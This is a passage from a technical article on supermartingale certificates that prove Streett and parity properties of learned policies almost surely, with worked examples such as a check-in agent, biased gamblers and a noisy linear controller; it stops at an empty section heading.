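# Supermartingale certificates for learned policies: proving Streett and parity properties with probability one

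## The policy, its environment and the property to be proved

A supermartingale certificate proves that a system with random behaviour has some long-run property with probability one. It is a function that assigns a non-negative number to every state, chosen so that the number falls on average in a prescribed way as the system runs. It is named after the supermartingale in probability theory, a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value.

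Earlier certificates each covered one class of property, such as the termination of a randomised program or the stability of a control system. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, gave the first certificate for all omega-regular properties, which are the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. The same mathematics applies when a learned policy, typically a neural network, chooses the system's actions. A certificate covers the system's whole infinite future, which testing finitely many finite runs cannot do, but only if the policy and its environment meet the certificate's assumptions.

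### One Markov chain from two parts

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A state must include everything about the environment that affects what happens next, such as the positions and velocities of both the cart and the pole when a cart balances a pole.

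A policy π is the rule that picks an action, or a distribution over actions, from the current state. With a fixed policy no choice remains open, and averaging over the policy's actions leaves a single transition kernel, the function that gives the distribution of the next state for each present state:

T(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The resulting process is a Markov chain called the closed loop. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) model learned policies this way in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, for finite, countably infinite and continuous state spaces.

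The running example is a toy agent that is either working (W) or checking in with a person (C). At each working step, the policy asks for a check-in with probability 0.25, and the person answers a request with probability 0.8. The closed loop depends only on the product of these probabilities, so the chain moves from W to C with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays at W. From C it always returns to W. A policy that asks at every step, paired with a person who answers one time in five, produces the same chain. A proof about the chain is therefore a proof about the policy and environment together, and it no longer applies as it stands if the same policy is paired with a less responsive person.

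The kernel must also stay the same over time and depend only on the present state. Continued training changes the policy's weights and hence the kernel. If the policy uses its history, the kernel depends on that history too, unless the history becomes part of the state. Abate and colleagues (2024) handle a policy with known, finite memory by adding state variables to hold that memory. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, point out that the best policy for the long-run objectives discussed below generally depends on history.

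A run is an infinite sequence of states, and the kernel and the starting distribution together determine the probability of any measurable set of runs. The toy agent could conceivably stop checking in and work forever, since each step of such a run has positive probability. But the chance that an agent at W stays there for the next n steps is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.11 for ten steps, about two in ten billion for a hundred, and zero in the limit. The probability that the last check-in comes at any given step is therefore zero, and the probability that there is a last check-in at all is also zero, because a countable sum of zeros is zero. The agent therefore checks in infinitely often *almost surely*, meaning with probability exactly one, although exceptions are conceivable.

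### Properties of infinite runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard language for such properties. Its formulas start from propositions about a single state and add operators for time. G p means that p always holds, F p that p eventually holds, X p that p holds at the next step, and p U q that q eventually holds and p holds until then. Yang and colleagues write three familiar control tasks in LTL. Keeping a pole upright on a cart is G up, driving an underpowered car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G up.

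Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted these properties into a hierarchy around 1990. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) restates it in terms of the finite beginnings of a run. Safety requires a condition to hold at every beginning, reachability (also called guarantee) at one or more, and recurrence at infinitely many. Persistence requires it to hold at all but finitely many, and so at every beginning from some point on.

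No finite observation can decide whether an unknown system satisfies a recurrence or persistence property. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) explains that any finite execution has one continuation that satisfies "p infinitely often" and another that violates it. For example, an agent that has checked in a thousand times may keep checking in forever or may never do so again.

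Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence form reactivity, the top class of the hierarchy, which covers all omega-regular properties and hence all of LTL. The toy agent's property, *if it works forever, it checks in forever* (G F W → G F C), belongs to this class. In this two-state chain, the condition "if it works forever" makes no difference because the agent always goes back to work. It would matter if the agent could finish its task and stop. A run that ends in a "done" state has only finitely many working steps, so it satisfies the property even without any check-ins, which is presumably what the property's author wants.

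The literature on certificates commonly uses two notations for reactivity. A *Streett pair* (A, B) consists of two sets of states, and a run satisfies it if the run visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. A *Streett condition* is a finite set of such pairs, and a run must satisfy all of them. The toy agent's property needs only one pair, with A = {W} and B = {C}. The simpler classes of property can also be written as Streett conditions if an automaton, described below, records what has happened so far.

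| Property | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | the record "p has failed" | empty |
| Reachability | F p | the record "p has not yet held" | empty |
| Recurrence | G F p | all states | states where p holds |
| Persistence | F G p | states where p fails | empty |

If B is empty, a run can satisfy the pair only by visiting A finitely often. In the safety row, the record of a failure is permanent, so a run that visits A finitely often never visits it.

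A *parity condition* gives each state a numbered priority and requires the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often in a run to be even. Some definitions use the largest priority instead, or require it to be odd. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2026) gives translations between Streett and parity conditions in both directions. To turn a Streett pair into a parity condition, assign priority 2 to the states in B, 3 to those in A but outside B, and 4 to the rest. If a run visits B infinitely often, the smallest recurring priority is 2 and the run passes. If it visits B finitely often and A infinitely often, the smallest is 3 and the run fails. If it visits both only finitely often, only priority 4 recurs and the run passes. For the toy agent, W has priority 3 and C has priority 2.

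In the other direction, a parity condition with priorities 1 to 2d becomes d Streett pairs. In the i-th pair, A contains the states of priority at most 2i − 1, and B contains those of priority at most 2i − 2. The toy agent's priorities give one trivial pair, with both sets empty, and the pair ({W, C}, {C}). The second pair is equivalent to ({W}, {C}), because every visit to C is also a visit to B. Converting a Streett condition with many pairs into a single parity condition is computationally demanding, but it is straightforward to convert it into several parity conditions that must all hold, one for each pair.

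### Running an automaton alongside the chain

Some properties depend on more than the current state of the chain. For example, "the agent never works three steps in a row" is a safety property, but the state W does not show how long the agent has been there. A small automaton keeps track by counting consecutive working steps (0, 1, 2). On the third, it moves to a failure state that it never leaves.

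Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Streett automaton, which consists of a finite set of states with a starting state, a transition function δ and a Streett condition over the states. A *labelling function* gives the set of propositions that hold in each state of the chain. At each step, the automaton takes the set for the chain's current state as input, and δ determines exactly one next automaton state from that input and the current automaton state. In the worst case, the number of automaton states is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) gives a construction that attains this bound for parity automata.

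The *product construction* then runs the chain and the automaton together. A state of the product is a pair (s, q) of a chain state and an automaton state. When the chain moves from s to s′, the automaton moves from q to δ(q, L(s′)), where L is the labelling function, and the product makes this joint move with probability T(s, s′). (Some papers use the label of s instead, which delays the automaton by one step but doesn't change which runs are accepted.) The product is again a Markov chain, and the automaton's Streett pairs carry over to it. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) state that the original chain satisfies the formula with exactly the probability that the product satisfies its Streett condition. The rest of the analysis can therefore use these pairs of sets instead of the formula.

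The automaton must be deterministic. Verification tools for ordinary programs often use Büchi automata, which accept a run that visits some marked set of states infinitely often. Büchi automata need nondeterminism to express every omega-regular property. At some steps several moves are possible, and the automaton accepts if any sequence of choices succeeds. These choices have no probabilities, so the product would no longer be a Markov chain, and the expected value at the next step, on which every supermartingale depends, would be undefined.

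The 2024 paper by Abate and colleagues gives an example with a continuous state x, which starts at 100 and evolves by x′ = κx + w. Here w is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and κ is the control policy's only parameter. The property is that x never drops below −1 and eventually stays between −1 and 1 forever. Three automaton states suffice: "above the band", "inside the band" and a permanent "fallen below". The product pairs each of these states with a continuum of values for x. In Streett form, A contains "above" and "fallen", and B is empty. The property holds when κ = 0.5.

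### Finite chains need only their graph

A certificate is unnecessary if the product has finitely many states. The product can then be drawn as a graph with an arrow from one state to another wherever the transition has positive probability. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of states that can all reach one another, and a *bottom* component is one that no arrow leaves. With probability one, the states a run visits infinitely often are exactly the states of some bottom component. This is a classical theorem, quoted in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025).

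Every state in a component with an exit has a path out that the run follows with positive probability. If we fix one such path for each state, then because there are finitely many states, these paths have a smallest probability p > 0 and a maximum length of n steps. The chance that the run is still inside after k·n steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. A similar argument shows that a run inside a bottom component keeps returning to each of its states.

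The property therefore holds almost surely exactly when every bottom component that the chain can reach from its start satisfies the Streett or parity condition. A component satisfies a Streett pair if it contains no state of A or at least one state of B, and it satisfies a parity condition if its smallest priority is even. Esparza and colleagues use the same test with Rabin pairs, the dual form of Streett pairs.

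The toy agent's two states form a single bottom component. It contains W, which is in A, and C, which is in B, so the agent passes. The function with value 5 at W and 0 at C is a certificate, since it drops by one on average at each working step. For the rule against three working steps in a row, the only bottom component of the product consists of states in which the automaton has recorded a failure, so the agent breaks the rule with probability one. It would also break a limit of a million steps with probability one, because 0.8 to the millionth power is above zero and the agent runs forever. The same holds for every fixed deadline, even though the agent almost surely checks in infinitely often.

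Abate and Ichtchenko give an example with two bottom components. A run either alternates between states s₁ and s₂ forever, or passes once through s₃ and stays in s₄. With A = {s₁, s₃} and B = {s₂}, the component {s₁, s₂} passes because it contains s₂, and {s₄} passes because it contains nothing from A, so the property holds almost surely. The example then adds a fifth state, s₅, which is in A. The run enters s₅ with probability 1/3 and never leaves. The component {s₅} fails because it contains a state from A and none from B, so the probability of the property drops to 2/3.

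Computing that 2/3 requires the transition probabilities. For finite chains this can be done with linear algebra in polynomial time, as *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) notes. To decide whether the probability is exactly one, the component test uses the transition probabilities only to check whether they are zero. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011) makes the same observation about its algorithms, which use only the graph.

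Someone who knows which transitions of a finite chain are possible can get the right verdict without knowing their probabilities, but the verdict doesn't show how long the waits between visits to B will be. If the toy agent's 0.2 were one in a billion, the arrows would be the same and the agent would still check in infinitely often almost surely, but with a billion working steps between check-ins on average. If it were zero, the arrow from W to C would disappear, {W} would become a bottom component without a state of B, and the property would fail.

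### Infinite state spaces, where the graph fails

Supermartingale certificates can be used when the state space is infinite, and they exist because the graph test does not work there. The 2024 paper by Abate and colleagues presents its certificate as a method for infinite-state systems, to which the standard finite-state algorithms do not apply. Kura and Unno write, in defining their chains, "We do not assume that the state space S is finite".

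The graph test can fail for a walk on the natural numbers. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) considers a gambler whose fortune goes up by one with probability 0.51 and down by one with probability 0.49, until it hits 0 and stays there. The graph test would wrongly conclude that ruin is certain, because there is a path to 0 from every fortune and {0} is the only bottom component. A gambler who starts with fortune x is ruined with probability (49/51)ˣ, which is about 0.67 for x = 10, and otherwise the fortune drifts upwards forever. If the two probabilities are swapped, ruin becomes certain, although the graph is the same. *Probabilistic Total Store Ordering* (2022) treats the whole family of these walks and recalls the classical result that the walk reaches 0 almost surely whenever a step down is more likely than a step up.

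The argument for finitely many states fails when there are infinitely many, because it needs a smallest escape probability p and there may be none. For example, (49/51)ˣ falls below any positive bound as x grows.

In a second gambling example, from Abate and Ichtchenko, an arbitrarily small bias changes the probability of satisfying a Streett pair from zero to one, although the graph of possible transitions stays the same. A gambler bets one dollar at a time and may borrow without limit, winning each bet with probability 1/2 while solvent but only (1 − ε)/2 while in debt, for some small ε > 0. The pair A = {solvent}, B = ∅ requires the gambler to end up in debt for good, which happens almost surely. If ε were zero, the walk would be fair everywhere and would return to solvency infinitely often with probability one, so the same property would hold with probability zero.

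Continuous states add a more basic problem, because a graph with arrows only for transitions of positive probability may have no arrows. In the example x′ = 0.5x + w, the noise w is uniform over an interval, so each individual next value has probability zero.

Some infinite chains do behave like finite ones. Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr (2007), in *Decisive Markov Chains*, call a chain decisive for a target set if almost every run either reaches the target or reaches a state from which the target is unreachable. As with finite chains, whether a run of a decisive chain reaches the target with probability one, or visits it infinitely often with probability one, depends only on the graph. All finite chains are decisive. So are chains with a finite set of states that almost every run reaches, which include standard models of message channels that lose messages at random. The upward-drifting gambler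 is the typical exception, because ruin remains possible at every moment but, with positive probability, never happens. There is no particular reason to expect a neural controller with real-valued inputs to produce a decisive chain, so someone would have to prove that it does.

There are broadly two approaches for the remaining systems. One divides the state space into a grid, builds a finite chain that approximates the original, and applies the finite test to that chain. The other works on the original chain and looks for a certificate, a function whose expected change can be compared with a bound at each state, so it needs no graph or grid.

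### What the proofs take for granted

The state space therefore need not be finite, but the method does rest on other assumptions. The expected next value of a certificate depends on the transition kernel, so the kernel must be known or have reliable bounds. On infinite chains, even a small error in the kernel can matter, since changing a transition probability from 0.49 to 0.51 can change whether a property holds with probability one. The closed loop must also have a fixed Markov state, which means that the policy's weights stay fixed and the state includes all memory and external conditions that affect the next step.

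The inequality that defines the certificate must hold at every relevant state. There may be infinitely many of these, so a solver must be able to check the inequality by calculation. This is harder when the kernel contains a neural network or the certificate is one. The property must also be formal. Yang and colleagues describe the labelling function as a classifier that maps each state to the truth values of the propositions. For a cart and pole, "upright" is defined by an angle. For the toy agent, C is a state by definition. For an agent that works through written messages, somebody has to decide which messages count as checking in with a person, and any mistakes in that decision carry over to the proof.

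## How a Streett supermartingale proves a property

A run violates a Streett pair (A, B) only if it visits A infinitely often and B finitely often. The 2024 certificate of Abate, Giacobbe and Roy excludes such runs by means of a function V that gives every state s a non-negative number. Write E[V(next) | s] for the average value of V one step after s, weighted by the transition kernel. V is a *Streett supermartingale* if there are constants ε > 0 and M > 0 such that

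- E[V(next) | s] ≤ V(s) − ε when s is in A but outside B,
- E[V(next) | s] ≤ V(s) + M when s is in B,
- E[V(next) | s] ≤ V(s) when s is in neither set.

If such a function V exists, the chain satisfies the pair almost surely. On average, V falls by at least ε at each visit to A outside B and can rise only at visits to B. If a run kept returning to A after its last visit to B, V would have to fall without limit, but V is finite and cannot go below zero.

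For the toy agent's pair ({W}, {C}), the certificate is V(W) = 5 and V(C) = 0. At W the expected next value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, which is one less than V(W), so ε = 1. From C the agent always returns to W, so V rises by 5, which M = 5 allows. Kura and Unno note that requiring ε = 1 loses no generality, because dividing V and M by ε turns any certificate into one with ε = 1.

If the agent moves from W to C with some other probability p > 0, V(W) = 1/p works. If p = 0, the expected next value at W is V(W), so the expected value cannot fall as required and no certificate exists.

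Unlike the graph test, the inequality also distinguishes the two gamblers of the previous section. Take A to be all fortunes above zero and B to be empty, so that the pair requires ruin. If the gambler wins a dollar with probability 0.49 and loses one with probability 0.51, then V(x) = x falls by 0.02 on average at every positive fortune, and ruin is certain. With the probabilities swapped, V(x) = x rises by 0.02 on average. The function −x would fall, but it has no lower bound, and V must be non-negative. Without that requirement, −x would let us wrongly conclude that a gambler with ten dollars is certain to be ruined, when the true probability is about 0.67.

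### Why a fall on average is enough

The budget argument leaves a gap, because the inequality limits only averages. When the toy agent is at W, V falls by five with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays the same, so it falls by one only on average. In principle, V could fall on average because it drops a long way on a few runs, while never dropping on the rest.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy close the gap with a convergence theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. It is a standard tool in stochastic optimisation, where, as Neri and Powell (2024), in *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem*, explain, researchers use it to prove that methods such as stochastic gradient descent converge. Suppose V₀, V₁, V₂, … are non-negative random numbers, and at each step n there are a loss Lₙ ≥ 0 and a gain Gₙ ≥ 0, both fixed by what has happened so far, such that

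E[Vₙ₊₁ | the past] ≤ Vₙ − Lₙ + Gₙ.

If the gains have a finite sum almost surely, then almost surely Vₙ converges and the losses have a finite sum too. (The full theorem also allows Vₙ to grow by a percentage at each step, provided the percentages have a finite sum. Streett supermartingales don't need this.)

For a Streett pair, Vₙ is the value of V at the n-th state. The loss Lₙ is ε if that state is in A but not in B, and zero otherwise. The gain Gₙ is M if the state is in B, and zero otherwise. The total gain is therefore M times the number of visits to B, which is infinite on any run that visits B infinitely often. The usual form of the theorem assumes that the total gain is finite on almost every run, so it does not apply to a chain that visits B infinitely often with positive probability.

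Robbins and Siegmund also proved a version that applies run by run, which *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) restates without the loss term. If E[Zₙ₊₁ | the past] ≤ Zₙ + Gₙ, then Zₙ converges to a finite limit on almost every run where the gains Gₙ have a finite sum, even if the sum is infinite on other runs. The Streett result follows from this in four steps.

1. Let Zₙ be the current value plus all losses so far: Zₙ = Vₙ + L₀ + … + Lₙ₋₁. It is never negative.
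2. One step later, the expected value has fallen by at least Lₙ, apart from the gain, and the running total of losses has grown by exactly Lₙ. These cancel, so E[Zₙ₊₁ | the past] ≤ Zₙ + Gₙ.
3. On a run that visits B finitely often, the gains have a finite sum. On almost every such run, Zₙ therefore has a finite limit.
4. Since Vₙ ≥ 0, the losses can never add up to more than Zₙ, so their sum is finite. Every loss that isn't zero equals ε, so there are only finitely many of them, and the run visits A outside B finitely often. It also visits B finitely often, so it visits A finitely often altogether.

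Almost every run that visits B only finitely often therefore visits A only finitely often, and so satisfies the pair. Runs that visit B infinitely often also satisfy it.

A certificate also bounds the average number of visits to A before the first visit to B. The expected value of V starts at V(s), falls by at least ε for each such visit, and can't become negative, so the average is at most V(s)/ε. Kura and Unno derive this bound for ε = 1. For the toy agent the bound is 5, which is exactly the average number of working steps between check-ins. For the losing gambler with ten dollars it is 10/0.02 = 500 bets, which is also the exact average.

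The bound is on the number of visits to A, not on elapsed time. Steps outside both sets don't count toward it, so a run may take any number of them between visits to A. The convergence theorem doesn't give a time bound either. Neri and Powell explain that it has no general rate of convergence, because it includes Doob's supermartingale convergence theorem as a special case, and convergence there can be arbitrarily slow. They prove a weaker bound on how far along the sequence one must look to find a long stretch in which it barely changes. Someone who needs check-ins within an hour therefore needs a different property that includes the deadline.

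### Earlier rules as special cases

The method of adding the losses back is older than the 2024 paper. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013) used it in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* to prove that randomised programs terminate almost surely. Their *ranking supermartingale* is a quantity that has a lower bound and falls by at least ε on average at every step until the program stops. They add ε to this quantity for every step taken. The sum is a supermartingale with a lower bound, so it converges on almost every run. If such a run went on forever, the quantity would equal the convergent sum minus ε times the number of steps, and would eventually fall below its lower bound, so almost every run must stop.

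One of their examples is a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts 30 units ahead and moves one unit per step. The hare stays put with probability one half and otherwise jumps a random distance between 0 and 10, so it moves 2.5 units per step on average. The program stops when the hare is in front. The hare could stay put forever, but the tortoise's lead shrinks by 1.5 units per step on average. The hare can finish at most 9 units in front, so the lead plus 9 is never negative. The lead plus 9 is a Streett certificate with A = "the race is still on", B empty and ε = 1.5. It starts at 39, so the race lasts at most 39/1.5 = 26 steps on average.

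Ranking supermartingales generalise a 1953 theorem by F. G. Foster about Markov chains that model queues. In 2016 Chakarov and colleagues went beyond termination and gave rules for persistence and recurrence. Kura and Unno observe that the recurrence rule is the Streett rule for a pair in which A contains every state outside B. V must then fall everywhere except on B, the set to which the run should keep returning. In the persistence rule, B is empty and A contains the states outside the target. V must fall outside the target and may not rise on average inside it.

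The 2024 inequality lets A and B be any two sets. States may belong to neither, and in those states V only has to avoid rising on average. This freedom extends the method to every omega-regular property. The inequality is still only a sufficient condition. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* that it can fail to certify a system that satisfies its property. The next section covers such systems.

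### Supporting invariants

The three inequalities don't have to hold at states the process can never reach. A *supporting invariant* is a set I of states that contains every possible starting state and from which the next state is in I with probability one. The process therefore stays in I forever with probability one, so it is enough to check the inequalities on I. Kura and Unno get the same effect by deleting all states outside I from the chain.

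For some properties, most of the proof consists of finding the invariant I. For a safety property, A is the permanent record of a failure and B is empty. If I contained a failure state, V would have to fall by ε on average at every step from then on, which is impossible for a non-negative function. The invariant must therefore exclude every failure state. V = 0 then satisfies all three inequalities, so proving a safety property this way only requires finding a set that contains the start, excludes failure and is never left.

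The process must have zero probability of leaving I. Even a probability of one in a million per step is too high, because the process would then almost surely leave I during an infinite run. But making I larger than necessary may include states at which V doesn't fall as it should, so finding I and finding V are parts of the same problem.

### One function for each pair

A Streett condition with several pairs needs a function for each pair, though the functions can share one invariant. Each function shows that the set of runs violating its pair has probability zero. The union of these finitely many sets also has probability zero, so almost every run satisfies all the pairs.

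A single function generally can't prove every pair, because different pairs can require it to fall in opposite directions. Suppose the toy agent must also satisfy the reverse property, the pair ({C}, {W}), which says that if it checks in forever, it works forever. The original pair requires a fall at W, so V(W) must exceed V(C) by at least 5ε. The reverse pair requires a fall at C, from which the agent always goes to W, so V(W) must be smaller than V(C). A second function, with value 0 at W and 1 at C, proves the reverse pair. It falls by 1 at C and rises by 0.2 on average at W, which is allowed because W is now the set B.

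### Processes that are not Markov chains

The four-step proof does not use the Markov property. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy state their theorem for any adapted random process, meaning that each Vₙ depends only on what has happened up to step n. The inequality must then hold at every step given the whole history, and the values may also depend on that history.

In a Markov chain, the expected next value depends only on the current state. If the kernel is also the same at every step (the chain is then *time-homogeneous*), checking one inequality per state covers all times and all histories. Without these two conditions, we would have to check a separate inequality for every possible past.

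Sometimes a simple bound covers them all. Suppose the person in the toy example answers more readily on some days than on others, or grows tired of frequent requests. If the chance of a check-in at a working step, given the history so far, never drops below 0.2, then V(W) = 5 and V(C) = 0 still work, because the expected next value at W is never more than 4. The agent almost surely checks in infinitely often, even though the exact probabilities are unknown and the process isn't a Markov chain in W and C.

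Even if the chance of checking in is above zero at every step, the agent may check in only finitely often. Suppose the chance is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. If it stayed fixed at any one of these values, the chain would have a certificate. But because it keeps shrinking, the chance that the agent never checks in is the product of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, which is exactly one half. Even when the agent does check in, it almost surely does so only finitely often, because the chances have a finite sum. The certificates for the separate steps do not combine into one for the whole process, because the value required at W grows without limit. Likewise, a certificate computed for today's policy and user does not guarantee the property if either keeps changing.

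### A controller with a continuous state

The 2024 paper's control example shows how the parts of the proof work together when there are infinitely many states. The system is x′ = κx + w, where x starts at 100 and the noise w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The property requires x to settle between −1 and 1 without ever dropping below −1.

For κ = 0.5 the following invariant and certificate work.

| Automaton state | Values of x in the invariant | V |
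|---|---|---|
| Above | more than 1, at most 100 | x |
| Inside | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Fallen | none | not needed |

The invariant contains the start. From a state above the band, the next x lies between 0.4 and 50.1, and from a state inside the band it lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The process therefore never leaves the invariant and never reaches "fallen".

At a state above the band, the next value of V is x′ if x′ is above 1, and zero otherwise. Since x′ is positive, the expected next value is at most the average of x′, which is 0.5x. V therefore falls by at least 0.5x in expectation, which is more than 0.5 because x is above 1, so we can take ε = 0.5. Inside the band, V is zero and stays zero. All the inequalities hold, so x almost surely settles in the band without ever dropping below −1.

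The proof is valid, but its bound is loose. V starts at 100, so the average number of steps above the band is at most 100/0.5 = 200. The actual number is always seven, because x halves at each step and the noise never adds up to more than 0.2.

The same argument works for other policies. With V unchanged, any κ from 0 to 0.9 gives a fall of at least 1 − κ above the band. Negative values down to −0.009 also satisfy the property, because the first step takes x into the band. The property does not hold almost surely for κ outside the range from −0.009 to 0.9. If κ is below this range, the first step can take x below −1. If κ is just above it, at 0.91 for example, the noise can push x out of the band from x = 1, and it does so repeatedly over an infinite run.

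The result also depends on the noise being bounded. If w is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, no bounded interval is an invariant, because each step has some chance of landing outside it. With κ = 0.5, x would be below −1 in only about two of every 10¹⁸ steps, but over an infinite run it would almost surely go below −1 at some point, so the property holds with probability zero. No practical test would reveal the difference between bounded and Gaussian noise.

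With Gaussian noise, x still satisfies the weaker property of returning to the band infinitely often. This corresponds to the Streett pair in which A is the set of states outside the band and B is the set of states inside it. The certificate is V(x) = x², whose expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.01. In expectation, V falls by at least 0.74 outside the band and rises by at most 0.01 inside it.

### Finding the function by computer

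A person guessed V in these examples. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy automate the search by fixing a *template*, a formula for V with unknown coefficients. For the controller, a suitable template is a linear function ax + b with separate a and b for each automaton state. The bounds of the invariant, the constants ε and M, and the policy's parameter κ can also be unknowns. The computer then has to decide whether any values of the unknowns make the conditions hold for all x in the invariant. If so, it returns a policy and a proof that the policy works.

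If the templates are polynomials and the dynamics make the expected next value a polynomial too, this question involves only polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. The noise enters only through its averages. For example, if V(x) = x² and the noise w has mean zero, the expected next value is κ²x² plus the average of w², whatever the shape of the noise distribution. Alfred Tarski showed in the mid-twentieth century that an algorithm can decide every question of this form, although the computation required rises steeply with the number of variables.

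The 2024 method is therefore *complete relative to the template*, meaning that if any values of the unknowns give a valid certificate and policy, the algorithm will find some. If it finds none, no certificate of that shape exists, but a polynomial of higher degree might work, or the property might be false. The property might also be true but have no Streett supermartingale of any shape. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan give the example of a fair random walk that stops when it drops below zero. The walk almost surely stops, but no ranking supermartingale can prove it.

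A faster version of the algorithm applies when V and its expected next value are piecewise linear, meaning that the state space splits into regions with a linear formula on each. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy then reduce the search to a problem for a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan had earlier shown how to use Farkas' lemma to reduce infinitely many linear inequalities to finitely many. By this lemma, if some linear constraints on x can hold together and they imply another linear inequality, then that inequality can be derived by multiplying the constraints by non-negative numbers, adding them up, and possibly weakening the result. The computer therefore only has to find the multipliers. In the controller example with κ = 0.5, it must show that 0.5x ≥ 0.5 whenever x ≥ 1, and the multiplier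 is 0.5. For the race, the supermartingale requirement on the template c₁ × (hare's position) + c₂ × (tortoise's position) reduces to the single condition 2.5c₁ + c₂ ≤ 0. The tortoise's lead, with c₁ = −1 and c₂ = 1, satisfies this condition because the left side is −1.5.

For a fixed program with linear updates, all the conditions on the coefficients are linear, so the search is fast. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan tried it on eleven programs with two to ten variables, including a roulette strategy, a robot estimating its own position and a cart steered over rough ground. Each took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The tool found no useful martingale or supermartingale for one of them, an inverted pendulum with random disturbances, so its speed on small linear problems is little evidence that it would work on the balancing tasks common in reinforcement learning. All eleven runs were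 also simpler than the 2024 algorithm's task, because they involved neither Streett pairs nor an unknown policy.

Searching for the policy at the same time is harder because the conditions are no longer linear, even for a linear controller. The expected next value of ax + b is aκx + b, in which the unknown a multiplies the unknown κ. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy built a prototype that handles such products and used it on example verification and control problems. Their policy templates are simple formulas with a few parameters, while a neural network has thousands or more and usually no polynomial form. Later methods for neural policies train a second network to serve as V instead of solving for its coefficients.

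## What the first rule misses, and certificates that are complete

Some systems obviously satisfy a Streett pair but have no Streett supermartingale. Kura and Unno give an example, a short program with no randomness. Its outer loop sets a counter m to n, its inner loop counts m down to zero, and the outer loop then adds one to n and starts again. In the toy agent, W corresponds to the inner loop and C to the outer one. The agent works for one step and checks in, works for two steps and checks in, then for three, and so on. Every stretch of work ends, so the agent checks in infinitely often and satisfies the pair ({W}, {C}).

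Suppose this agent had a Streett supermartingale V with ε = 1 and M = 100. V could rise by at most 100 at each check-in and would have to fall by at least 1 at each working step. If V starts at zero, then after k stretches it is at most 100k − k(k + 1)/2, which is negative for k = 200. A larger M or a higher starting value only makes V negative later, because the gains grow in proportion to k and the losses in proportion to k², so no function can work.

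The same bookkeeping shows what the bound M is good for. In any chain with a Streett supermartingale, adding up the inequalities over the first n steps gives

ε × (expected visits to A outside B) ≤ V(start) + M × (expected visits to B).

If B keeps recurring, the chain therefore makes at most about M/ε visits to A per visit to B in the long run. For the original toy agent this bound is 5, which is the exact ratio. The agent with growing stretches exceeds every such bound, since its first k stretches last (k + 1)/2 steps on average. The formula G F W → G F C sets no minimum frequency for the check-ins, so a complete proof rule for it has to accept this agent, even though a person who relies on the check-ins might well call its behavior a failure.

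### Counting visits to A before B

For a starting state s, let N be the number of visits to A before the first visit to B, counting s itself. Kura and Unno call the chain *positively recurrent* for (A, B) from s if N has a finite expected value, and *null recurrent* if N is finite almost surely. Their null recurrence includes positive recurrence, whereas Markov chain textbooks usually reserve "null" for the case where the expected value is infinite.

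Null recurrence from every state is equivalent to almost-sure satisfaction of the pair from every state. If N is infinite on a run, the run visits A infinitely often and never visits B, so it violates the pair. Almost-sure satisfaction therefore makes N finite almost surely. Conversely, every run that violates the pair has a time step after which it keeps visiting A but never visits B. There are only countably many time steps, so if violating runs had positive probability, some fixed step would have this property with positive probability. N would then be infinite with positive probability from some state the chain can occupy just after that step, contradicting null recurrence. The condition must hold from every state because a run that starts in B has N = 0 whatever it does later.

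A *generalised Streett supermartingale* drops the limit on the rise at B and keeps the other conditions, with ε = 1. V must still fall by at least 1 on average in states in A but outside B, and may not rise on average in states in neither set.

For the agent with growing stretches, let V be zero at a check-in and otherwise the number of working steps left in the current stretch. V falls by one at each working step, and its ever larger jumps at C no longer matter.

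Kura and Unno prove that such a function exists exactly when the chain is positively recurrent from every state. Let h(s) be the expected value of N from s, with infinity allowed. Then h satisfies three equations:

- h(s) = 0 when s is in B,
- h(s) = 1 + E[h(next) | s] when s is in A but outside B,
- h(s) = E[h(next) | s] when s is in neither set.

These equations may have several non-negative solutions, and h is the smallest. We can compute h by starting with the zero function and repeatedly substituting the current function into the right-hand sides. After n rounds, this gives the expected count over the first n states of the run, which rises towards h as n grows. A generalised certificate V is non-negative and at least as large as the right-hand sides evaluated at V. The approximations therefore never exceed V, so h ≤ V and h is finite. Conversely, if h is finite everywhere, then h is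 a certificate.

V(s) is therefore still an upper bound on the average number of visits to A before B, and the smallest certificate equals that average.

### When the average is infinite

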